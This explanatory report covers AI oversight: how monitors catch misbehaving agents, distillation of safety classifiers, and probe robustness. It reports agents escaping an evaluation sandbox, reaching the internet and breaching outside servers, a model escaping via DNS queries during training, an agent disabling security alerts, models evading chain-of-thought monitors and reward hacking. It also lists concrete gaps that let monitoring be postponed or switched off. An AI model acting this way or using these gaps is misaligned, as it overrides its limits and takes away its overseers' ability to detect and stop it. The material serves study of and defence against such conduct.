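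Evidence from OpenAI's internal traffic is hard to apply to its customers because the external system has a narrower task and no routine human review. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI adds that its internal traffic reflects the habits of its own researchers, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face replay

The best-known evidence for the system comes from an incident in which OpenAI was not using it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, agents running an internal research model exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal software proxy and reached the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

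After expanding the system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving it. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they accessed external services.

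The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay does show that the records contained enough evidence for the new monitors to raise an alarm early. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this one and knew what the agents had done. The case was therefore no longer an unseen test, even if nobody deliberately tuned the monitors to it. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitors, whereas live agents might notice and try to evade them.

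OpenAI's conclusion also depends on how quickly a person would have responded. The July incident began in an evaluation, and under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night or on the weekend. An alert from an evaluation on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning, about twice the 30 hours that the replay appears to gain. An automatic pause would avoid this delay, but not every alert triggers one.

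OpenAI's September case is better evidence because the monitors caught it live. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen their containment. The run was in the category with the most complete coverage and round-the-clock paging, so the response shows what the system can do under favourable conditions. A single detection is also no basis for estimating how many escapes the monitors missed.

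To estimate that, OpenAI would need cases whose answers it already knows. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same series. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference came from optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, according to Diario TI, so outsiders can't tell whether "significantly more" means 60% instead of 40% or 99% instead of 95%.

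### What outside reviewers found

Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They assessed the system as it stood up to 21 July, before the expansion, so this was a different version from the one in the replay.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that the system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Between May and July, the system may also have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to monitor because it did not check compaction events. If both figures describe the same traffic, the monitors reviewed roughly 68% to 85% of it.

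This estimate is only an average, and agents could in principle have influenced where the gaps occurred. The monitor ran when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. Two settings in the Codex software's requests could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also found a way for Codex agents to bypass their security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions.

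An agent can disable part of its oversight without trying to evade it. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

The expanded system addresses some of the reviewers' findings. It now checks Codex traffic at each compaction, which limits how long an agent can put off a review, because an agent that keeps working eventually fills its context window. The planned 30-minute checks would set a firmer limit. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. Diario TI reports that one fix was still in progress at the end of October, and that METR corrected an earlier notice stating that OpenAI had fixed everything.

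The terms of the review also limit what the public can learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers called the review a pilot and expect future ones to be more transparent. They still found practical faults that testing the monitor's accuracy on saved transcripts would have missed, because many of them affected whether the monitor ran at all.

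### The dependence on chain of thought

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Much of the layered system depends on monitorability, because the reviewer reads the chain of thought and the later layers investigate only what has already raised suspicion.

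Penalising a model for incriminating reasoning can teach it to hide its misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in the training data. This removes the direct incentive to hide, but a model that cheats successfully keeps its reward unless something else catches the cheating.

Some indirect pressure to evade the monitor may remain. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or stop it. If it repeatedly drops runs that produce many flags, the models it keeps may include some that misbehave less and some that are harder to catch. This pressure is far weaker than a penalty on every sample, but it would be hard to avoid entirely, since a developer who never acted on the flags would have little use for them.

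According to Diario TI, OpenAI has found that its advanced models, including Astra, have more control than before over what their chain of thought reveals. OpenAI also found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Commenting on that finding, thezvi argues that reading the chain of thought has little value left where it matters most, or soon will. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The tests show that the model can evade these monitors, not that it does so in ordinary work. But a developer who relies on the monitors to detect deliberate concealment needs them to work on a model that tries to evade them.

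Activation probes could be a partial backup, because they don't depend on what the model writes. But frontier training runs don't use the probes, so the system there depends heavily on a reviewer that reads text. Actions are harder to hide than intentions, so a reviewer may notice an unexpected network connection even if the model's reasoning looks harmless. It will have more trouble with misconduct that looks like ordinary work, such as a model deliberately doing a task badly.

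### Other developers

Anthropic combines probes with language models in Constitutional Classifiers++, its system for guarding against misuse. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. OpenAI's misalignment monitors run after the agent has acted, so they don't delay its work but can't prevent the first harmful step. Google's researchers have also studied combinations of probes and language models for Gemini. These combinations can reduce both compute and errors.

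Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and claims that probes can detect it in real time and at scale. These are the company's findings about its own method. The title's claim that models know when they are reward hacking also goes further than a probe's accuracy can establish.

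In November 2026, Goodfire also used probes to train models. According to Booth, the company gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that it told them not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe's signal to penalise models for cheating during training, and claims this makes them cheat much less. So far it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

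OpenAI made the opposite judgement about training on a monitor's output, and leaves rewards unchanged. Goodfire's method penalises activations instead of written reasoning, which may be harder for a model to get around, but the risk is similar. Training could stop the model from cheating, or it could change the activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. In the puzzle experiment, researchers can tell which happened by counting how often the model opens the file. They usually can't count cheating directly in live traffic, so they would need another monitor that wasn't used in the training.

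## What can a distilled copy do for monitoring, and what does it lose?

A developer who can't afford to run a large monitor on all traffic can distil it into a small student and run that instead, as Anthropic did with the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++. Researchers also distil opaque models into surrogates, copies simple enough for an auditor to read. Either kind of copy can differ from the original in ways that its test scores don't reveal.

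### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described the standard distillation procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The developer collects a set of inputs, called the transfer set, records the teacher's output for each one, and trains the student to reproduce those outputs. The inputs don't need human labels, so the developer can use ordinary traffic.

The simplest output to copy is the verdict, or hard label. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, which contains more information. Suppose that a teacher gives a question about mixing bleach a 2% probability of being harmful and a cake recipe 0.01%. Both have the hard label "harmless", but the soft labels show that the teacher considers the bleach question much closer to harmful. Since both probabilities are near zero, the difference has little effect on training. Hinton and colleagues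 therefore soften the probabilities with a temperature T. If zᵢ is the teacher's logit for class i, the softened probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 4, the probability of harm becomes 27% for the bleach question and 9% for the recipe, a difference large enough for the student to learn from. The student uses the same temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards.

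If some inputs also have true labels, the developer can train on both kinds of label at once:

L = α · H(y, q(1)) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p(T), q(T))

Here y is the true label, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy. The first term penalises the student for being wrong and the second for differing from the teacher. Minimising the second term is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight α sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the true labels had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the second term's influence on training by roughly that factor.

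"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained on the large one's soft labels (the probabilities it gave each digit) at a temperature of 20. However, the results for Anthropic's probe showed that soft labels aren't always necessary.

### A safety classifier for ordinary processors

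Some organisations have to run their safety classifier on ordinary processors (CPUs), where a model with billions of parameters can take seconds per request. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built distilled models for this setting. Most of the researchers work at Quickium, a Brazilian technology company.

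Their teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, an openly available safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It sorted about 97,000 prompts from public datasets into "safe" or one of seven harm categories, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. The researchers trained six students on these hard labels alone. The simplest was a regression on short sequences of words and letters, and the largest was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters.

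They tested every model on 6,361 other prompts, of which 600 were harmless. The teacher had no part in labelling any of the prompts, so the scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and is averaged over the seven categories.

| Model | Parameters | F1, standard prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time per request |
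|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | Not reported | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word-and-letter regression | Not applicable | 0.529 | 0.533 | Not reported | 25.2% | 1 ms |

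The Qwen student flagged almost as many harmful prompts as a teacher 16 times its size. Its false positive rate was lower by six prompts out of 600, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers kept the harmless test prompts out of training but drew them from the same datasets as the training data. This probably helped the students, so they may raise more false alarms on unfamiliar traffic. The 128-millisecond figure is for a compressed version of the Qwen student, and that version scored only 0.467 on the standard prompts.

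More than 99% of the prompts that the Qwen student flagged were harmful, but nine in ten of all the test prompts were harmful. If 1% of live exchanges were harmful and the student's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. That precision could still be enough for the first stage of a cascade.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save even more memory by distilling the classifier's judgement into the model that responds to the user. This may suit a phone, but it leaves no separate monitor whose flags a developer could log.

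### Inherited errors and rare categories

A faithful student repeats its teacher's mistakes. The teacher, Llama Guard, missed about a quarter of the harmful test prompts. In the harmful advice category it found only about 14%, and the students did about as badly. da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect the category's definition is at fault, because models of very different sizes all failed on it.

The researchers had noticed two kinds of error in the teacher's labels and corrected them in the training data. Llama Guard often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 synthetic prompts that they knew contained it. It had also marked some prompts as safe that came from two collections of exclusively harmful requests. They relabelled about 150 of these and discarded 90. In both cases, the researchers could tell that the teacher was wrong because they knew where the prompts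 came from. Live traffic doesn't come with such a record, so similar errors would be much harder to find.

A student can achieve a low average loss while ignoring rare categories such as self-harm, which only about 1,300 of the training prompts concerned. The researchers therefore weighted the positive examples of each category by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12. For self-harm the weight is between 8 and 9. When they removed this weighting from one of their smallest students, its F1 score for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and the share of all harmful prompts it flagged fell from 49% to 26%. Its false positive rate also fell, but only because it flagged fewer prompts overall. They ran this comparison once, with one kind of student, but the effect is large.

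### Fidelity and accuracy

When flags are rare, overall fidelity barely distinguishes a useless copy from a fairly good one. If a teacher flags 1,000 of 100,000 exchanges, a student that always answers "safe" agrees with it 99% of the time. A student that reproduces 700 of the teacher's flags and adds 300 of its own agrees 99.4% of the time. The share of the teacher's flags that each student reproduces is more informative, at 0% for the first and 70% for the second.

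High fidelity limits how much recall the student can lose, but the limit depends on how common harm is. If d is the fraction of all exchanges that the teacher flags but the student passes, and h is the fraction that are harmful, the student's recall can be at most d/h below the teacher's. In the example, d is 0.3%. If 1% of exchanges are harmful, the student could lose up to 30 percentage points of recall. If only 0.3% are harmful, it could miss every harmful exchange that the teacher catches.

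Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of high fidelity. The Qwen student flagged 70.8% of the 5,761 harmful test prompts, and its teacher flagged 73.6%. They could have agreed on as many as 97% of the prompts or as few as 44%, depending on whether they missed the same ones. da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not report the agreement rate. Low agreement might be welcome to a developer who wants a filter, because two monitors that miss different prompts catch more together, but it would be a serious problem for an auditor who wants to learn about the teacher by studying the student.

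In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used control students to separate an image classifier's fidelity to its teacher from its accuracy. Each control copied a different, independently trained teacher. If distillation passed on a teacher's particular habits, that teacher's own student should agree with it much more than the controls did. The controls often agreed with it almost as much, which suggests that student and teacher agreed largely because both classified the same pictures correctly.

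For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs. The researchers measured agreement by the similarity of written answers, so the result applies less directly to a monitor's verdicts.

### Why a copy may fail outside its transfer set

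The distillation loss depends only on how the student behaves on the transfer set. If every request for bomb-making instructions in that set contains the word "bomb", a student that understands the request can have the same loss as one that only detects the word. The two will differ when a user avoids the word, but the training does not favour the one that would still agree with the teacher.

Stanton and colleagues tested how much of this problem better transfer data could solve. On a simple handwritten-digit task, extra data raised agreement on new pictures above 99%. On photographs in 100 categories, the best of many ways of varying the transfer set reached 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Basic cropping and flipping, at a temperature of 4, already gave 84.5%, so the choice of data was probably not the main obstacle.

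The larger problem was that students often failed to match the teacher even on the transfer set. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. It agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The student reached nearly 100% when the researchers started it close enough to the teacher's final weights, but from a random start, training settled on a worse solution. Extra data increased agreement on new pictures but made the transfer set harder to match.

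A monitor with only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", is presumably easier to copy than a classifier with 100 categories, although Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in classifying film reviews by sentiment. Their test data came from the same source as their training data, so a copy could agree with the original even less on live traffic that differs from the transfer set.

Soft labels can sometimes make up for missing examples. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits, although the teacher had been trained on 3s. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because one number in the model, its bias for answering "3", was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student misread only 14. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently conveyed much of what a 3 looks like. But the researchers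 chose the correction using the test data, which included 3s. A developer would likewise need labelled examples of a rare harm to discover that the threshold for it was wrong.

### What the main score leaves out

The threshold problem arises more generally when a student is poorly calibrated. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 80% of the exchanges it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A student whose scores run lower than its teacher's may rank exchanges just as well but flag fewer at the same threshold. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. A student can therefore match its teacher's accuracy and still need a new threshold.

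The developer has to set that threshold on suitable data. da Cruz Filho and colleagues used 0.5 for every harm category rather than tuning a separate threshold for each, because their development data contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on that data would have lowered the thresholds without measuring the extra false alarms.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that such losses are common and that researchers rarely report them. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection": developers compare student and teacher on only a few outputs and inputs, and the student can differ on everything else. This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but it collects examples from other studies, including lost calibration, weaker resistance to attacks and worse performance on rare cases. In one study, distilled models for computer code kept their ordinary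 accuracy, but their performance under attack fell up to 285% further.

Wang proposes that developers publish a short statement of what the student must preserve, how they tested it, and which losses they accept. For the first monitor in a cascade, a developer might commit to ranking self-harm messages as accurately as the teacher does, including messages with slang missing from the transfer set. It might accept more false alarms because a larger model reviews every flag. Wang adds that some differences are improvements, such as when the teacher refuses too much and the student refuses less.

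### Surrogates that people can read

Auditors can't learn much about what a monitor responds to by looking at billions of weights. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik distilled neural networks into decision trees (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

Their algorithm, TREPAN, labels the training examples with the network's answers. Ordinary tree-building methods run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate artificial cases and have the network classify them. It next expands the branch with the highest value of

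reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch. A branch that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 5% of cases and agrees on half scores 0.025, so it has to wait. To keep the trees readable, Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 tests, and a rare kind of case might never get a test of its own. This may be acceptable in a summary of typical behaviour, but a safety auditor is often most interested in the rare cases.

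On four tasks, the distilled trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. In the heart disease task, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the distilled tree 81.8%, and a tree trained directly on the patient data 71.0%. So the trees retained much of what the networks had learned, but in the task with the lowest agreement, an auditor relying on the tree would be wrong about the network's decision in about one case in seven.

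TREPAN needs unlimited access to the network. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for auditors who have only a set of past cases with the model's scores and the actual outcomes. The auditor trains one readable model to predict the scores and another of the same type to predict the outcomes. Each model adds up separate contributions from inputs such as age, which the auditor can plot and compare. If being 18 adds more to the predicted outcome than to the predicted score, the original model may underestimate the risk of 18-year-olds.

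The researchers first tested this method on models they already knew something about. It recovered the exact values of the three weights in a simple formula for weapon possession from the formula's scores. It also correctly separated the eight inputs that the Chicago police reported using in a risk score from eight they reported not using.

The method worked less well on COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The surrogate assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes supported. But no surrogate, however complex, reproduced the scores with a typical error below about two points on a ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 more scored defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues also found that the two models tended to make large errors on the same people, which would happen if COMPAS used useful information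 missing from the data. The racial difference could come from COMPAS itself or partly from missing inputs, and an auditor cannot tell which from the surrogate.

This problem is likely to be worse for monitors that read text, because someone has to turn the text into readable inputs first. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used their word-and-letter regression as a baseline, but it is also a surrogate of this kind. An auditor could list the words it weights most heavily. But the regression flagged about 151 of the 600 harmless prompts, while its teacher flagged 29, so the two disagreed on at least 122 of them. For those prompts, the list would explain the student's mistakes and misrepresent the teacher.

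### What developers can repair

A developer can make a student or surrogate more robust to changes in traffic by dividing the transfer set into groups by language, topic or conversation length, and minimising disagreement in the worst group instead of average disagreement. This keeps large groups from outweighing small ones in training, but probably lowers average fidelity. It only helps with changes the developer anticipated. Adding arbitrary data is no substitute, since student models in experiments by Stanton and colleagues got worse on every measure when trained on noise or unrelated pictures.

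A second repair is to keep collecting teacher labels on live traffic, which corrects for an outdated transfer set. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the teacher rechecks a random 5%. If the teacher flags 1% of those and the student misses 30% of the exchanges the teacher flags, the developer gets 150 new examples of the student's misses every day. As with OpenAI's 5% sample, the teacher has to recheck exchanges that the student passed. Fresh labels don't remove the difficulty of training a student to match its teacher, and they can't supply missing inputs, as the extra COMPAS scores showed.

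The same daily sample can trigger an alert when teacher and student start to disagree more often. With 50,000 rechecked exchanges, a rise in disagreement from 0.6% to 0.8% means about 400 cases a day instead of 300, far more than chance would explain. The developer learns that something has changed before anyone has labelled the new traffic, but not which monitor is right. In the Quickium tests, DistilBERT flagged at least 201 harmful prompts that its teacher missed, and treating every disagreement as the student's error would have counted these as mistakes. A new harm that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges would appear in the sample only about every other day, too rarely to change the overall rate.

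None of these methods can find an error that teacher and student share. If the teacher fails to flag an unfamiliar kind of misconduct, its fresh labels train the student to miss it too, and the two will agree on the wrong answer. To find such cases, the developer needs other evidence, such as human review of exchanges that neither monitor flagged, or reports of incidents. The developer can then use the human labels as true labels in the distillation loss, with enough weight for the student to learn the correct answer where its teacher is wrong.

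## How well do monitors hold up when the traffic changes?

Fresh labels can repair a monitor after its traffic changes, but until then the developer relies on the old monitor. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, measures how much worse a monitor can get when traffic changes. The researchers trained probes almost entirely on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, longer conversations and disguised attacks. A simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Pooling the token scores differently reduced the misses to 8.6% and 3.0%. No probe or language model did nearly as well on the conversations and the disguised attacks.

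### The cyber-misuse test

The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. This is difficult because malicious requests resemble security professionals' questions, and both resemble ordinary programming. The probes classified only the user's input, so the study doesn't show whether they would detect a reply that turns harmful halfway through.

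The training set had about 3,200 examples. Nearly all were short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The researchers kept four kinds of test data out of training altogether:

- ordinary long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted of a coding question plus whole code repositories
- long attacks, in which a malicious request sat at the start of such a prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository
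- known jailbreaks, which are published tricks for altering a prompt so that a model complies, applied to the short attacks
- rewritten attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each short attack inside a story

Even the familiar categories differed somewhat between training and test. The ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding and came from a different Google product than those in training. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation data that contained only short attacks and short prompts unrelated to coding, so the thresholds were not tuned to the new traffic.

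To compare monitors on one number, the researchers used a weighted error,

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on everyday prompts.

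The table gives the main results as percentages. It leaves out the two sets of harmless security questions, but the weighted error includes them.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
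| Linear probe, running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
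| Rolling-window probe, MultiMax pooling in use | 8.1 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.21 |

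Applying the published weights once to each of the nine error rates doesn't reproduce the last column. It gives Flash about 3.1% instead of 2.04%, so the researchers probably counted some datasets more than once or grouped them differently. Flash has the lowest error in both calculations.

### Why the linear probe missed long attacks

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short malicious request can have little effect on the average of a long, otherwise harmless prompt. Suppose a probe scores each of the 20 tokens in a malicious request +4 and every other token −2, and flags any prompt whose average is above 0. If the prompt has 50 tokens, the average is (20 × 4 − 30 × 2)/50 = +0.4, and the probe flags it. If it has 10,000 tokens, the average is about −1.99, so the probe misses it. A completely harmless prompt would average −2. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because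 the averages of ordinary prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.01.

The highest-scoring ten-token window still averages +4, however long the prompt is. The probe had detected the attack, but averaging its scores over the whole prompt hid the detection. This is why changing the pooling method could recover most of the lost performance without training on long prompts.

### Three ways to pool the scores

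Google's newer probes first pass each activation vector through a small two-layer network, which outputs yⱼ for token j. Each probe has several "heads" (ten by default in the rolling-window design), and each head h scores tokens using its own list of weights, vₕ.

An attention probe also has a second list, qₕ, which determines how much each token counts:

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

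This helps with moderately long prompts. In the example above, suppose that q · y is 5 higher for the malicious tokens than for the rest, so that each counts about 148 times as much. In the 50-token prompt, they get 99% of the weight and the score is about +3.9. Their share falls to 23% in the 10,000-token prompt, where the score is −0.6, and to 0.3% with 900,000 tokens, where the score is almost −2 again. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks. The researchers say at one point that its problem on long prompts is flagging too much, but their table shows that it flagged no ordinary long prompts.

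MultiMax replaces the average with a maximum:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Each head in the MultiMax probe contributes its highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't dilute the score. But a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token that scores very high. If one token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, and tokens were independent, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of those ordinary prompts.

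The rolling-window probe is a compromise. For each head it computes an attention-weighted average over every run of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − w + 1 to t

f = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here vⱼ is the head's score for token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and w is 10. As with the 16-token average in Constitutional Classifiers++, one odd token usually can't cause a false alarm, whereas a malicious request normally fills at least one window. Google's researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks. That miss rate is consistent with 7 misses out of 231, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%.

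An older method that Anthropic proposed for long texts takes the highest running average of a linear probe's scores. It also caught nearly all long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its low miss rates elsewhere in the table are therefore much less impressive than they look.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised about as many false alarms as the rolling-window probe. However, the long prompts' activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, and training cost 22 times as much. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It produced a design similar to MultiMax, which wasn't given to it. That design's score on long prompts is weaker evidence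 than the other probes' scores, because the search used some long prompts to choose between designs.

The new pooling barely reduced performance where the traffic hadn't changed. In tests with Google's open model Gemma-2 9B on public datasets with matching training and test data, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-window probe 0.979. A developer who tested only on familiar data would therefore have slightly preferred the attention probe, which failed on long prompts.

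### Did a probe beat the language models?

In the results table in the fourth version of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the rolling-window probe with MultiMax pooling beats only one of the language models, Flash Lite. Its weighted error is 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The paper still says that this probe outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere it makes the more modest claim that its best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, which the table supports.

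The stronger claim may be left over from an earlier calculation. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed so many. With the old weight, two rolling-window probes beat every language model, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro, but both probes missed about 70% of rewritten attacks. Even with that weight, the probe named in the text had an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's.

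These small differences don't mean much. A probe's result depends on the random numbers at the start of training, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation data. They then resampled these runs to estimate how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time, but the AlphaEvolve probe only 51%. It is fairly certain that better pooling helps, but unclear which of the better designs is best.

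A probe's error bar shows how much the result would vary with another 100 training runs, while a language model's shows the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases. Neither includes the other's source of error, so a developer can't tell from the bars alone whether a probe and a language model really differ.

The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, which makes it attractive to use the two in a cascade. In Google's version, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and Flash judges the rest. The paper gives Flash's share of the prompts as about 8% in one place and 3% in another. The cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the intervals again overlap. The researchers also chose the best cascade by comparing thresholds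 on the test results. They consider this harmless because only one setting varied, but it probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

The second monitor, Flash, can't catch attacks that the probe confidently passes, and the mean-pooled probe in the example gives a long attack nearly the same low score as a harmless prompt. A developer has to fix this dilution in the probe or send a random sample of low-scoring traffic to a second monitor, as OpenAI does.

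### More favourable results from the high-stakes study

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, McKenzie and colleagues were much more optimistic about changes in traffic, reporting "robust generalization" from synthetic training data to realistic test data. Their average AUROC above 0.91 supports this, but in several respects their test data were closer to their training data than Google's test data were to its own.

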